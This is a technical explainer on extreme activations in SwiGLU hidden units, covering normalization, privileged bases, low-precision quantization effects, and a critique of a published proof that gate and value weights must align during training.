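# Extreme activations in SwiGLU hidden layers and whether training privileges individual gated units

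## What is a hidden unit in a SwiGLU layer, and what would it mean for training to privilege it?

SwiGLU (Swish-gated linear unit) is a feed-forward layer used in transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models. The layer computes a few thousand intermediate numbers from an input vector and combines them into an output vector. Each intermediate number belongs to one hidden unit and is the product of a gate and a value. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced the design, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that have since adopted it.

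Engineers who run or train such models in low-precision number formats noticed that a few hidden units reach values far larger than the others, often on only a handful of tokens (the words and word fragments a model divides text into). In some of these units, the gate and the value depend on the input in nearly the same way. Training may give certain individual units a special role. Another possibility is that multiplication makes hidden units special from the start, and that we should expect some large products. Deciding between these explanations requires defining exactly what a hidden unit is and what "special" could mean.

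### The residual stream and its normalization

A transformer holds one vector per token and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers work on each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each coordinate of the residual stream is a residual channel. The model in Shazeer's experiments had 768 channels, and large models have thousands.

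Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update rule of the Llama models, which strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral, as

h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

where h is the token's vector and F is an attention or feed-forward layer. RMSNorm comes from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* by Zhang and Sennrich (2019). It divides every channel by the root mean square of the whole vector, then multiplies each channel by its own learned factor, the gain γ:

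RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n)

Before the gains are applied, dividing h by its root mean square gives a vector of length √n, whatever the size of h. Suppose h has 4,096 channels, one at 1,000 and the rest at 1. Its root mean square is about 15.7, so the division reduces the large channel to about 64, almost the full length of the vector, and every other channel to about 0.06.

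The next layer receives a vector normalized to a standard length, however large the residual stream grows. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, therefore measured the residual stream and the inputs to each weight matrix separately, and found that the residual stream's scale does not carry over to those inputs. An extreme value in a hidden unit has to come from the layer's weights and the direction of its input, not from the input's size before normalization.

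A weight matrix always directly follows RMSNorm, so we can multiply RMSNorm's gains into that matrix and drop them from the formula, as Sun and colleagues do. The layer's input is then x = √n · h / ‖h‖.

### The gated layer, unit by unit

In this notation a SwiGLU layer computes

y = D (Swish(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The learned matrices G, U and D are the gate projection, up-projection and down-projection, and ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. G and U each turn the n channels of x into a longer vector of m entries, and D turns the product of these two vectors back into n channels. Sun and colleagues report that m is typically three or four times n.

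Swish, also called SiLU, is the function Swish(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate is saturated when z is large in either direction. For a large positive z, the sigmoid is almost exactly 1 and Swish(z) is almost equal to z, so Swish(5) is about 4.97. For a large negative z, the sigmoid and Swish(z) are both almost 0, so Swish(−5) is about −0.03.

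Shazeer compared the SwiGLU layer with the older feed-forward design, which has two matrices and no gate. To keep the number of parameters equal, he gave the gated layer 2,048 hidden units instead of 3,072. After 524,288 training steps, the model with SwiGLU had a log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out text, of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the model with the older layer and the ReLU function. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

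Matrix notation hides the individual units. Written out, the same layer is a sum:

y = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ, with sᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

*Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to decide which units a model can skip at run time. Hidden unit i has gate weights gᵢ (a row of G), value weights uᵢ (a row of U) and output weights dᵢ (a column of D). The unit takes the dot product of the input with gᵢ and with uᵢ, applies Swish to the first, and multiplies the two results to get sᵢ. It then adds sᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. No unit's sᵢ depends on any other unit's.

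Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* that the product lets a SwiGLU unit grow with the square of its input, while an ordinary unit grows at most in proportion. Once the gate is open, sᵢ is close to (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x), so if both dot products rise tenfold, the unit's value rises about a hundredfold.

The size of sᵢ is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's value weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 makes its value ten times larger on every token without changing the layer's output. Quantization methods use this freedom. For example, *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) folds such scaling factors into the up-projection and their inverses into the down-projection. A unit with much larger values than its neighbours may therefore have small output weights and contribute little. Comparisons across units should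 use sᵢ times the length of dᵢ. Comparisons of one unit across tokens don't need this correction, because rescaling affects all tokens alike.

Hidden units and residual channels are easy to confuse because the literature calls both of them channels. Sun and colleagues use "spike channels" for coordinates of the residual stream, while Liu and colleagues use "intermediate channels" for hidden units. Fishman and colleagues call hidden units both "neurons" and "channels". A hidden unit exists inside one layer, which discards its value after the down-projection. A residual channel runs through the whole model, and every layer adds to it. The down-projection adds a weighted sum of the layer's hidden units to each residual channel, so each hidden unit contributes to many residual channels, in proportions set by its output weights.

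An extreme value that appears on a few tokens is called an activation spike if it is in a hidden unit and a massive activation if it is in a residual channel.

### Two senses of a privileged basis

A vector of m numbers has m axes, one per coordinate, which form a basis. Elhage and colleagues call this basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features, the properties of the input that a network represents, to line up with the axes. They say that activations inside feed-forward layers have a privileged basis and that the residual stream does not.

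*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a vector's individual axes are special. If we can multiply the vector by an invertible matrix M, multiply the weights that come next by M's inverse, and get an identical model with different coordinates, then nothing in the architecture distinguishes the original axes. An activation function applied to each coordinate separately "breaks the symmetry", because the inverse applied after the function generally no longer cancels the M applied before it.

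Two hidden units are enough to show where a SwiGLU layer breaks rotational symmetry. If the gates after Swish are 3 and 1 and both values are 2, the hidden vector is (6, 2). Rotating it by 45 degrees, which sends any pair (p, q) to ((p − q)/√2, (p + q)/√2), gives (2.83, 5.66). Replacing the down-projection matrix D with one of the same shape that first reverses the rotation keeps the layer's output the same for every input.

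Full-size models pass this test. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) inserts a rotation just before the down-projection, to spread any extreme entry over many coordinates, and multiplies the rotation's inverse into D. With similar rotations elsewhere in the network, running Llama 2 70B in 4-bit numbers raised its perplexity on the WikiText-2 text collection by at most 0.47.

Rotating the gates and the values separately by 45 degrees, before they are multiplied, has a different effect. The gates (3, 1) become (1.41, 2.83), the values (2, 2) become (0, 2.83), and their elementwise product is (0, 8). A second input with gates (1, 3) and the same values also gives (0, 8) after rotation, even though the original hidden vectors for the two inputs, (6, 2) and (2, 6), are different. The down-projection now receives the same vector for both inputs, and no choice of D can recover the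 difference.

The algebra shows what went missing. Write a₁, a₂ for the gates and b₁, b₂ for the values. The rotated product has the entries

½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) and ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

The result still contains the sum of the two units' values, but their difference is replaced by cross terms in which one unit's gate multiplies the other unit's value. QuaRot (Ashkboos et al.) builds the residual stream's rotation into the stored weights ahead of time, but rotating the hidden vector takes an extra operation every time the model runs, because the elementwise product keeps that rotation from being moved back into G and U.

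In the architectural sense, hidden units have a privileged basis before training begins, but no single unit is privileged. Swapping the three weight vectors of unit 700 with those of unit 701 doesn't change the function the layer computes. Standard initialization also draws every unit's weights from the same random distribution, so units initially differ only by chance.

In the other sense of the term, a basis is privileged if training produces structure that lines up with individual coordinates, whether or not the architecture encourages it. A basis can be privileged in either sense without being privileged in the other.

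Some channels of a transformer's residual stream stand out even though the architecture does not privilege them. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those channels produced values beyond a threshold of 6, far into the tails of the distribution. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should have spread over many channels. They then trained a version with a single gain for the whole vector and multiplied a random rotation into all its weights. Its loss barely changed, so the forward computation did not need those axes. The structure therefore came from something in training, which they tentatively identified as the optimizer.

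*Toy Models of Superposition* shows the opposite case, in which the architecture privileges individual units but features do not align closely with them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass ten input features through five hidden units with a ReLU function and reconstruct them. When the features were often active, single units came to represent single features. As the features became rarer, more units represented several features at once, and some networks contained both kinds of unit. Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features align with it. These networks are tiny and have no gates, so they establish only that both outcomes are possible. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had reported that most feed-forward units in real language models were hard to interpret, except for some about 5% of the way through the network that often responded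 to clusters of short phrases.

Extreme values are weaker evidence of a privileged axis in a SwiGLU hidden layer than in the residual stream. Any concentration on a residual channel is unexpected and needs an explanation, whereas the multiplication in a gated layer produces some large hidden values even before training. To show that training privileges individual units, one would have to find that it pushes particular units well past that untrained level, or that some computation the model relies on happens in single units rather than in combinations of many.

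### Why 8-bit and 4-bit numbers make extremes visible

Much of the evidence on these extremes comes from quantization, the practice of storing numbers in fewer bits. Language models usually compute in 16-bit formats, in which a few very large entries do little harm. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values and a 4-bit integer only 16. To use them, one picks a step size, divides every entry by it and rounds to the nearest integer. Czakó and colleagues give the usual symmetric rule:

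step = largest absolute entry / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

where b is the number of bits. The divisor is 7 for 4 bits and 127 for 8 bits. All entries that share a scale share this step, so the largest one decides how finely the format can represent the smallest. Take four numbers, and then make the last a hundred times larger:

| Original entries | Bits | Step | Entries after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −1, 2, 3.5 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.41, −0.99, 2.01, 3.5 |
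| 0.4, −1, 2, 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5, −1, 2, 3.5 |
| 0.4, −1, 2, 350 | 8 | 2.76 | 0, 0, 2.76, 350 |
| 0.4, −1, 2, 350 | 4 | 50 | 0, 0, 0, 350 |

Quantization preserves the extreme entry but rounds the ordinary ones to zero. *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (2026) derives a general bound on the rounding error of an ordinary entry, which grows in proportion to the outlier's magnitude.

Low-precision multiplication rounds its inputs, including the hidden vector that enters the down-projection. An extreme activation makes this rounding coarser for every entry that shares its quantization scale. With one scale per token, it affects the other hidden units on that token. With one scale for a whole tensor, which holds the hidden vectors of many tokens, an extreme activation on a single token affects all of them.

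Training in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, has a related problem. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so small entries are represented more accurately than in the table, but the range is narrow and each tensor still needs a scale. Fishman and colleagues explain that practical systems often choose that scale using values from earlier training steps, to avoid a second pass over the data. A sudden spike then falls outside the range. More recent schemes, according to *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), give different blocks of a tensor their own scales.

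Yang and colleagues measured how much the shared scale degrades a trained model. For each weight matrix, they computed the ratio between the largest and the median token in its input, then rounded the inputs of only the four matrices with the highest ratios. Perplexity rose from 7.37 to 11.77 for Llama 2 7B and from 8.35 to 69.45 for Mistral 7B. Rounding the inputs of four matrices from the middle of the ranking changed neither model's perplexity by more than 0.01. The experiment locates the extremes and shows that they seriously hinder quantization. It is weaker evidence about whether the extreme units matter to the model, since a shared scale preserves the largest entry and distorts the ordinary entries around it.

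## Where do the extreme values appear, and how large are they?

Rounding the inputs of four weight matrices raised Mistral 7B's perplexity more than eightfold, but in a feed-forward layer only the down-projection takes hidden units as input. The gate and up-projections take residual channels. Outliers reported "in the feed-forward layer" may be in either vector, or in the unnormalized residual stream between layers.

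Extreme values also differ in where they fall across tokens and coordinates. In a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate, they can be concentrated in a few rows (a few tokens), in a few columns (the same coordinates on many tokens), or in isolated cells (one coordinate on one token).

### The residual stream and the matrices that read it

Yang and colleagues ran 512 samples of web text from the C4 collection through gated models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, and through models with the older feed-forward design. They recorded the largest absolute value in the residual stream after each layer. They did the same for the inputs to four kinds of weight matrix: the attention layer's query and output projections, and the feed-forward layer's up- and down-projections. (The key and value projections share the query projection's input, and the gate projection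 shares the up-projection's.)

The residual stream reached large values in both groups of models, so massive activations do not require a gated layer. In the gated models, these activations appeared in the early layers where the input to the down-projection spiked, and persisted until the late layers, where that input spiked again. Yang and colleagues infer that the feed-forward layer helps amplify the residual stream.

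By contrast, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* that the largest outliers had a mean far from zero, so they resembled a constant offset more than an occasional burst. The researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and ran its checkpoints on the same 500,000 tokens. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its average absolute value was more than six times the average over the whole input. Outliers were most common in the inputs to matrices that read the residual stream. They emerged early in training, multiplied quickly, and then became somewhat rarer.

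Nrusimha and colleagues found the same pattern in two public models, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B. The input to the attention layer had outlier channels, while the input to the down-projection had none. Two differences explain most of the apparent contradiction with Yang and colleagues. First, Pythia and the billion-parameter model have no gates, so OLMo is the only gated model in the comparison. Second, the criterion averages over tokens, so it detects coordinates that are large on most tokens and misses rare spikes. For example, a hidden unit with an absolute value of about 1 on ordinary tokens and 1,000 on one token in every thousand averages about 2, well under the threshold of 6.

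### The input to the down-projection

Yang and colleagues found unusually large inputs to the down-projection in the early and late layers of the gated models they tested, while the inputs to the weight matrices in the ungated models stayed modest. They note that earlier studies had looked only at the residual stream between layers.

The spikes fell on a couple of tokens in each sequence, such as the marker that opens the text, a newline or an apostrophe. The first newline or apostrophe produced the largest value, and later ones produced modest values. Yang and colleagues used this pattern to build a short prefix for each model that triggers the spike in advance. They took one of the tokens with the largest values and searched the 200 most frequent tokens for one to put before it, so that its first copy would spike and a second copy would not. The resulting trigger is a full stop after "all"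 in Llama 2 7B, a newline after "how" in Mistral 7B, and an apostrophe after "I" in Llama 2 70B.

Yang and colleagues calculated the ratio between the largest and the median token in each matrix's input, and left the input unrounded if the ratio exceeded a chosen threshold. Three of 128 inputs exceeded the threshold of 49 in Mistral 7B, and three of 320 exceeded the threshold of about 78 in Llama 3 70B. Such ratios are rare, but rounding the four inputs with the highest ratios hurt Gemma 7B about as badly as Mistral 7B, raising Gemma's perplexity from 10.85 to 85.83. The ranking also includes the inputs to attention matrices, so hidden units may not account for the whole increase.

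Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report absolute sizes in *Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback*, a paper on training gated models with 8-bit integers. They ran five models on WikiText, ranked tokens and channels by the sum of their absolute values, and called the top 5% of each "outlier tokens" and "outlier channels". They then looked for the largest value in each group and among the remaining values.

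| Model | Gated layers | Largest value, outlier tokens | Largest value, outlier channels | Largest value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 606 | 124 | 151 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 6,559 | 623 | 575 |
| OLMo 7B | yes | 376 | 265 | 270 |
| GPT-2 XL | no | 56 | 58 | 30 |
| Pythia | no | 102 | 100 | 45 |

Maximum activations reach several hundred or several thousand in the gated models but stay near 100 or below in the ungated ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the multiplication of gate and value, and cite Fishman and colleagues for a single value above 20,000. They don't specify in their table where these maxima occur, although the surrounding discussion concerns the product of gate and value. The models also differ in training data and much else, and a unit's scale is partly arbitrary, so Qwen's larger numbers don't show that it relies more on its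 extremes than Llama does.

In a second, better-controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues also state where they measured. They trained GPT-2 Large with and without gates, keeping all settings identical except the width of the hidden layer, and compared the input to the down-projection in layer 20. With gates, a small fraction of entries were much larger than the rest. They attribute this to gating's product of two factors, which is large only when both are large. Because they normalized the magnitudes first, the comparison shows that gating concentrates the values more, but not how large the values are in absolute terms.

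### Changing the gate changes the range

If the product creates the extremes, a gate that grows more slowly should shrink them. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, tested this in a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters. Such a model has many small feed-forward layers, called experts, at each depth and sends each token through only some of them. For a positive gate input z, PowLU replaces Swish(z) with

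z^(3 / (√z + 1)) · σ(z)

and leaves the function unchanged for negative z. At z = 25, Swish gives 25 and PowLU gives 5. If the value is also 25, the unit's output is 625 with SwiGLU and 125 with PowLU. In fact the PowLU gate never rises above about 5.3, however large z becomes, so beyond that point only the value can make the product larger.

Jiang and colleagues recorded the hidden vector, which is the input to each expert's second matrix, after 400 billion tokens of training. The range from the smallest to the largest entry was much wider with SwiGLU than with PowLU. They also ranked the hidden units by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared values over tokens. SwiGLU had a group of units with large norms, while PowLU's norms were more even. This ranking does not distinguish rare large values from frequent moderate ones, because a unit that reaches 1,000 on a single token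 has the same norm as a unit that sits at 10 on ten thousand tokens.

PowLU's smaller range barely affected the loss. In a model with 47 million active parameters, the loss was 1.912 with PowLU and 1.910 with SwiGLU, and the loss curves nearly overlapped for models of up to 368 million active parameters. In 8-bit training of a larger model, the loss spiked with SwiGLU but stayed smooth with PowLU. A model evidently does not need values as large as SwiGLU allows. It may still need the units that produce them, since a unit can respond to the same tokens with values a fifth as large.

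Finer scales also reduce the harm without removing the extremes. NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, gives every group of 16 entries its own scale, so a spike coarsens the rounding of only 15 neighbours. Researchers disagree about how sensitive the down-projection is to rounding in this format. *TetraJet-v2* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when small OLMo 2 models were trained, a matrix labelled "ffn2", apparently the down-projection, was among the parts most sensitive to rounding. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attributes 45–55% of the feed-forward layer's rounding error to the down-projection. Yet its sensitivity score for Qwen3-1.7B, adjusted for the number of parameters, is 0.020 for that matrix and 0.039 for the up-projection, so the matrix with the largest rounding error in a layer need not be the one where rounding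 does the most harm.

### A few tokens, or the same unit again and again?

Outlier tokens and channels don't seem to account for all the extreme values. In the last column of Zhang and colleagues' table, which excludes both, values of 151 to 575 remain in the gated models. In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, these exceed the largest value in the outlier channels. Zhang and colleagues describe them as occasional outliers that appear randomly, and conclude that a separate scale for each token or each channel can't isolate them. Their training method instead cuts the matrix into blocks and stores the blocks with the largest entries in 16 bits.

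"Randomly" may be too strong, because the ranking depends on sums. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units per layer, so if one of them is 150 times its usual size on some token, the sum for that token rises by only about 1% and its rank barely changes. If the maxima come from the hidden vector, some of the leftover values could be ordinary spikes that occur in the same few units each time, on tokens with unremarkable sums. Telling these spikes apart from randomly occurring values would require listing which units produced the leftover values.

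*AdaHOP* (Kim, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) classifies matrices more formally, to decide which way to rotate each one before rounding it to 4 bits. It computes the variance of each column and measures how uneven these variances are by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. It does the same for the rows, then divides each score by the value that random data would give. A matrix is "column-wise" if its column score is more than twice its row score, "row-wise" if its row score is more than twice its column score, and "none" otherwise.

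In three models after 30 training steps, no matrix input was row-wise, and most were column-wise: 97 of 112 in Llama 3.2 1B, 216 of 252 in Instella 3B and 192 of 224 in Llama 3.1 8B. These counts mostly describe residual channels, because five of the seven matrices in each layer read the normalized residual stream. Kim and colleagues look at hidden units directly in a few examples labelled "feed_forward.w2", the down-projection's name in Llama's code. The inputs to this matrix were column-wise in both block 11 of Llama 3.2 3B and block 25 of Llama 3.1 8B.

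It is tempting to read "column-wise" as the opposite of a spike on a few tokens, but the arithmetic of the scores doesn't support this. Suppose one hidden unit takes the same extreme value on t tokens, and all other entries are small and even. The column score is then about √t times the row score:

- With t = 1, the two scores are equal and the label is "none".
- With t = 5, the ratio is about 2.2 and the label is "column-wise".

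A batch of eight sequences contains eight first tokens, so a single unit that spikes only on first tokens is enough to make the matrix column-wise. If k units spike together on the same t tokens, the ratio is √(t/k), so the label depends on how many units spike together. The spikes on a few tokens that Yang and colleagues report and the column-wise patterns that Kim and colleagues report can therefore come from the same hidden units.

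The evidence suggests that a typical outlier unit has ordinary values on most tokens and extreme values on some. Kim and colleagues report that outlier columns mix a few very large values with many ordinary ones. In the block 11 example, a column's variance predicted its rounding error better than its mean size did, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.87. Zhang and colleagues also found that large values are sparse even inside an outlier channel.

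The extremes are also unevenly spread over units. In the block 25 example, Kim and colleagues cropped the hidden vectors to 4,096 units and kept 16-bit precision for the 64 units whose values varied most. This cut the error in one of the matrix products used for training by about a quarter, although those 64 units are under 2% of the sample.

### Do the same coordinates stay extreme during training?

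A unit that is extreme at one checkpoint may be ordinary at the next, but if training gives particular units a special role, the same units should stay extreme, at least after that role is established. Kim and colleagues followed Llama 3.2 3B for 300 steps and found that the labels for its activations settled early and did not change. However, a label records that some columns dominate but not which ones, so the dominant columns could change from step to step while the label stayed the same.

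Dong and colleagues tracked the columns themselves over a much longer period, in models trained with NVFP4. In snapshots between steps 400 and 5,400, the largest values moved from one channel to another. In those between steps 14,200 and 20,400, they stayed in a small, fixed set of what the paper calls "hot channels". Dong and colleagues estimate that 5–8% of channels account for more than 60% of the accumulated rounding error. Their training method relies on this stability to compensate for the hot channels' rounding errors without searching for the channels again at every step.

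Whether these channels are hidden units depends on the projection and on whether the values are its inputs or its outputs. The up-projection takes in residual channels and outputs one number per hidden unit, the value before gating. The down-projection takes in one number per hidden unit and outputs residual channels. Dong and colleagues illustrate the move from drifting to fixed channels with the up-projection and the attention layer's output projection, and again with the value, output and query projections.

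The work gives conflicting evidence on whether the outliers are in a matrix's input or its output. The compensation method selects channels of the input, which suggests that the fixed channels at the up-projection are residual channels. But Dong and colleagues explain the down-projection's outliers, the most frequent in the feed-forward layer, by its "contracting back to the model dimension", which fits its output better. In that case, the fixed channels at the up-projection would belong to hidden units, but only to one of the two factors in their product. Under either reading, the plots that illustrate the drift don't show the gated product itself settling into fixed units.

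In a Qwen model, Dong and colleagues saw outliers line up along specific channels and persist from layer to layer. This also points towards residual channels, which, unlike hidden units, can carry outliers from one layer into the next. Hidden unit 700 in one layer, for example, has no connection to unit 700 in the layer above.

The training schedule may also explain part of the settling. Dong and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve. Smaller updates late in training would slow any drift. They say their conclusions rest largely on correlations observed during training. A direct test for hidden units would track the input to the down-projection throughout training and record which unit produced each spike and whether the same unit produced the next one.

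## Why do a unit's gate and value weights align, and must they?

Fishman and colleagues have come closest to tracking an individual outlier unit through training. They trained Llama 2 7B and recorded the gate and value weights of one hidden unit with extreme values. The two vectors started out almost unrelated and later became nearly parallel. They explain this with a theorem that if training penalizes large weights and the unit's gate is saturated, the two vectors must end up identical or exactly opposite. One step of the proof is wrong, and most hidden units in trained models are far from aligned. A narrower claim holds, and it fits units that spike.

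### What alignment changes

While a unit's gate is open, its value is close to (g · x)(u · x), where g and u are its gate weights and value weights. If u equals g, both factors are the same projection, and the unit outputs its square:

s ≈ (g · x)²

Multiplying x by c therefore multiplies s by c². When g · x = 5, the exact value of s, including the sigmoid, is 24.8, and an input ten times larger raises it to 2,500. The same change would raise the output of an ungated Swish unit only from 4.97 to 50.

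Any unit with an open gate grows quadratically, aligned or not. Since RMSNorm fixes the length of x at √n, a unit's value can rise inside a model only if the input turns towards its weights or the weights themselves grow. Over all inputs of that length, the product of an open gate and its value has these limits, where φ is the angle between g and u:

largest value ≈ n‖g‖‖u‖ (1 + cos φ) / 2

smallest value ≈ −n‖g‖‖u‖ (1 − cos φ) / 2

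With n = 4,096 and weight vectors of length 1, a unit's activation can reach 4,096 if its weights are aligned and 2,048 if they are orthogonal. For an input in a random direction, each projection is typically around 1, and so is the product. Aligning orthogonal weights thus doubles the largest possible activation, while doubling the length of both weight vectors quadruples it.

Alignment matters more for the sign of the output. If u equals g, the output is exactly z²σ(z), with z = g · x, which is never negative. An anti-aligned unit's output is never positive, and a unit with orthogonal weights can produce equally large outputs of either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated units, distinguish four cases by the signs of the gate input and the value, and note that these cases sometimes work quite differently. A fully aligned unit can produce only the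 two cases in which the signs match.

### A unit that aligned during training

Fishman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the open RedPajama dataset, once in 16-bit numbers and once in FP8. The loss of the FP8 run diverged after about 200 billion tokens, twice the length of the longest earlier FP8 runs. They also compared the largest activation in each layer over 50 consecutive training steps. These maxima were stable early in training, but much larger values appeared sporadically after 200 billion tokens.

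In the plotted outlier unit, the entries of g and u were barely correlated after 8 billion tokens. Between 125 and 210 billion tokens, the correlation rose sharply and the weight vectors grew longer. By 330 billion tokens the correlation was high. A second unit, shown in the appendix, ended with a strong negative correlation.

Two changes to the FP8 run located the cause of the divergence:

- **Leaving the input to the down-projection in 16 bits.** With everything else still in FP8, training converged. Rounding in attention or normalization was therefore not enough to make it diverge.
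- **Smooth-SwiGLU.** This method gives every hidden unit its own scale. It computes the unit's largest value, multiplies the value branch by a matching factor, rounds the product of gate and value, and divides the factor out again after rounding. An extreme unit then no longer coarsens the rounding of its neighbours. After training, the factors fold into the value weights and output weights, so they cost nothing when the model runs.

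Smooth-SwiGLU kept most of the speed advantage of FP8. Throughput rose by about 34% over 16-bit training, compared with 27% when the down-projection's input stayed in 16 bits and 37% for the full FP8 run that diverged. The finished model, which also stored the optimizer's state in FP8, performed about as well as the 16-bit one. It scored 68.37 against 68.3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and its WikiText perplexity was 5.55 against 5.59.

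These interventions show that rounding extreme hidden values destroyed the FP8 run. They do not separate the effect of alignment from that of weight growth, since both happened during the same part of training and either one raises the unit's largest value. They also do not isolate the gate's effect. Fishman and colleagues saw no instability when they trained a GPT-3-style model with the ungated GELU function in FP8, but that model had 125 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Llama 2 7B.

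Other experiments suggest that SwiGLU can also destabilize training above 8-bit precision. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) compared activation functions in models with layer normalization. Models with SwiGLU diverged much more often than those with GELU in low precision, but SwiGLU also destabilized training in high precision, which rounding to 8 bits cannot explain. Fishman and colleagues found that Smooth-SwiGLU gave smoother loss curves for a 700-million-parameter Llama model trained in 16 bits. Smooth-SwiGLU's scaling factors cancel in exact arithmetic, so if this difference is not chance, extreme values already do some harm at 16 bits.

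Scaling each unit separately also doesn't always solve the problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) added Smooth-SwiGLU when trying to reproduce an earlier recipe for 4-bit training. The gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training still grew with model size for Llama models of up to one billion parameters.

### The step in the proof that fails

The theorem concerns one SwiGLU unit inside a larger network. The training objective is the sum of the losses on all samples plus an L2 penalty of μ/2 times the sum of all squared weights. Fishman and colleagues assume that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of this objective is zero. They also assume that the gate is saturated, meaning that the sigmoid's slope σ′(g · xₙ) is almost 0 for every sample xₙ.

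Let δₙ be the derivative of the loss on sample n with respect to the unit's value. If δₙ is negative, a larger value would lower the loss. Setting the gradients for u and g to zero gives

Σ δₙ σ(g · xₙ) (g · xₙ) xₙ + μu = 0

Σ δₙ [σ(g · xₙ) + (g · xₙ) σ′(g · xₙ)] (u · xₙ) xₙ + μg = 0

With a saturated gate, the term containing σ′ vanishes, and the two equations take the same form. Write λₙ = −δₙ σ(g · xₙ) / μ and collect the samples in one matrix, A = Σ λₙ xₙxₙᵀ. Then

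u = Ag and g = Au

The matrix A is symmetric, because every xₙxₙᵀ is. Substituting one equation into the other gives u = A²u and g = A²g.

The derivation is correct up to this point. Fishman and colleagues then conclude that u and g are both eigenvectors of A, vectors that A only stretches or flips, with the same eigenvalue of either 1 or −1. That would make u equal to g or −g. But A²u = u requires only that applying A twice returns u. For example, the matrix that maps (a, b) to (a, −b) returns every vector to itself when applied twice, yet it sends (1, 1) to (1, −1). So u = (1, 1) and g = (1, −1) satisfy both equations, even though they are orthogonal.

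To see what the equations do imply, split the weights into a shared part and an opposed part:

p = (u + g) / 2 and q = (u − g) / 2, so u = p + q and g = p − q

The two equations give Ap = p and Aq = −q. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so p and q are too, and

‖u‖² = ‖g‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖²

cos φ = (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²) / (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

The gate and value weights must have equal length, but their cosine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Fishman and colleagues' conclusion applies to the special cases where p or q is zero.

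An L2 penalty on factors that are multiplied together is known to make them equal in length. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) derives a matrix version of this result. When the product of two weight matrices P and Q enters the loss, PᵀP = QᵀQ at any stationary point under this penalty. If doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, the penalty is lowest when the factors are equal in length. The same reasoning applies to the value and output weights of a SwiGLU unit, even if its gate is not saturated. An L2 penalty would thus remove the freedom to make a unit's values larger by shrinking its output weights.

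The version Fishman and colleagues published at ICLR 2025 contains the same last step, and a search found no published correction.

### A unit whose best weights are orthogonal

An actual loss can produce a matrix that breaks the proof, even in a very small problem. The example does not come from a paper, so this section gives every step.

Give a unit two inputs, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, −1), with targets K and −K. The loss is half the squared error on each input, plus the penalty (μ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖g‖²). Now consider the weights

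u = c(1, 1) and g = c(1, −1), with c² = K − μ

1. The gate input is c on both samples. The value is c on x₁ and −c on x₂.
2. As K grows, so does c. The sigmoid then approaches 1 and its slope approaches 0, as the theorem requires. The unit outputs c² and −c².
3. The derivatives of the loss are δ₁ = c² − K = −μ and δ₂ = −c² + K = μ.
4. Hence λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = −1, and A = x₁x₁ᵀ − x₂x₂ᵀ maps (a, b) to (a, −b).
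5. Applying A to g gives c(1, 1), which is u. Applying A to u gives c(1, −1), which is g.

Both equations hold, so the point is stationary in the limit of large K. The weights are orthogonal because u · g = c² − c² = 0.

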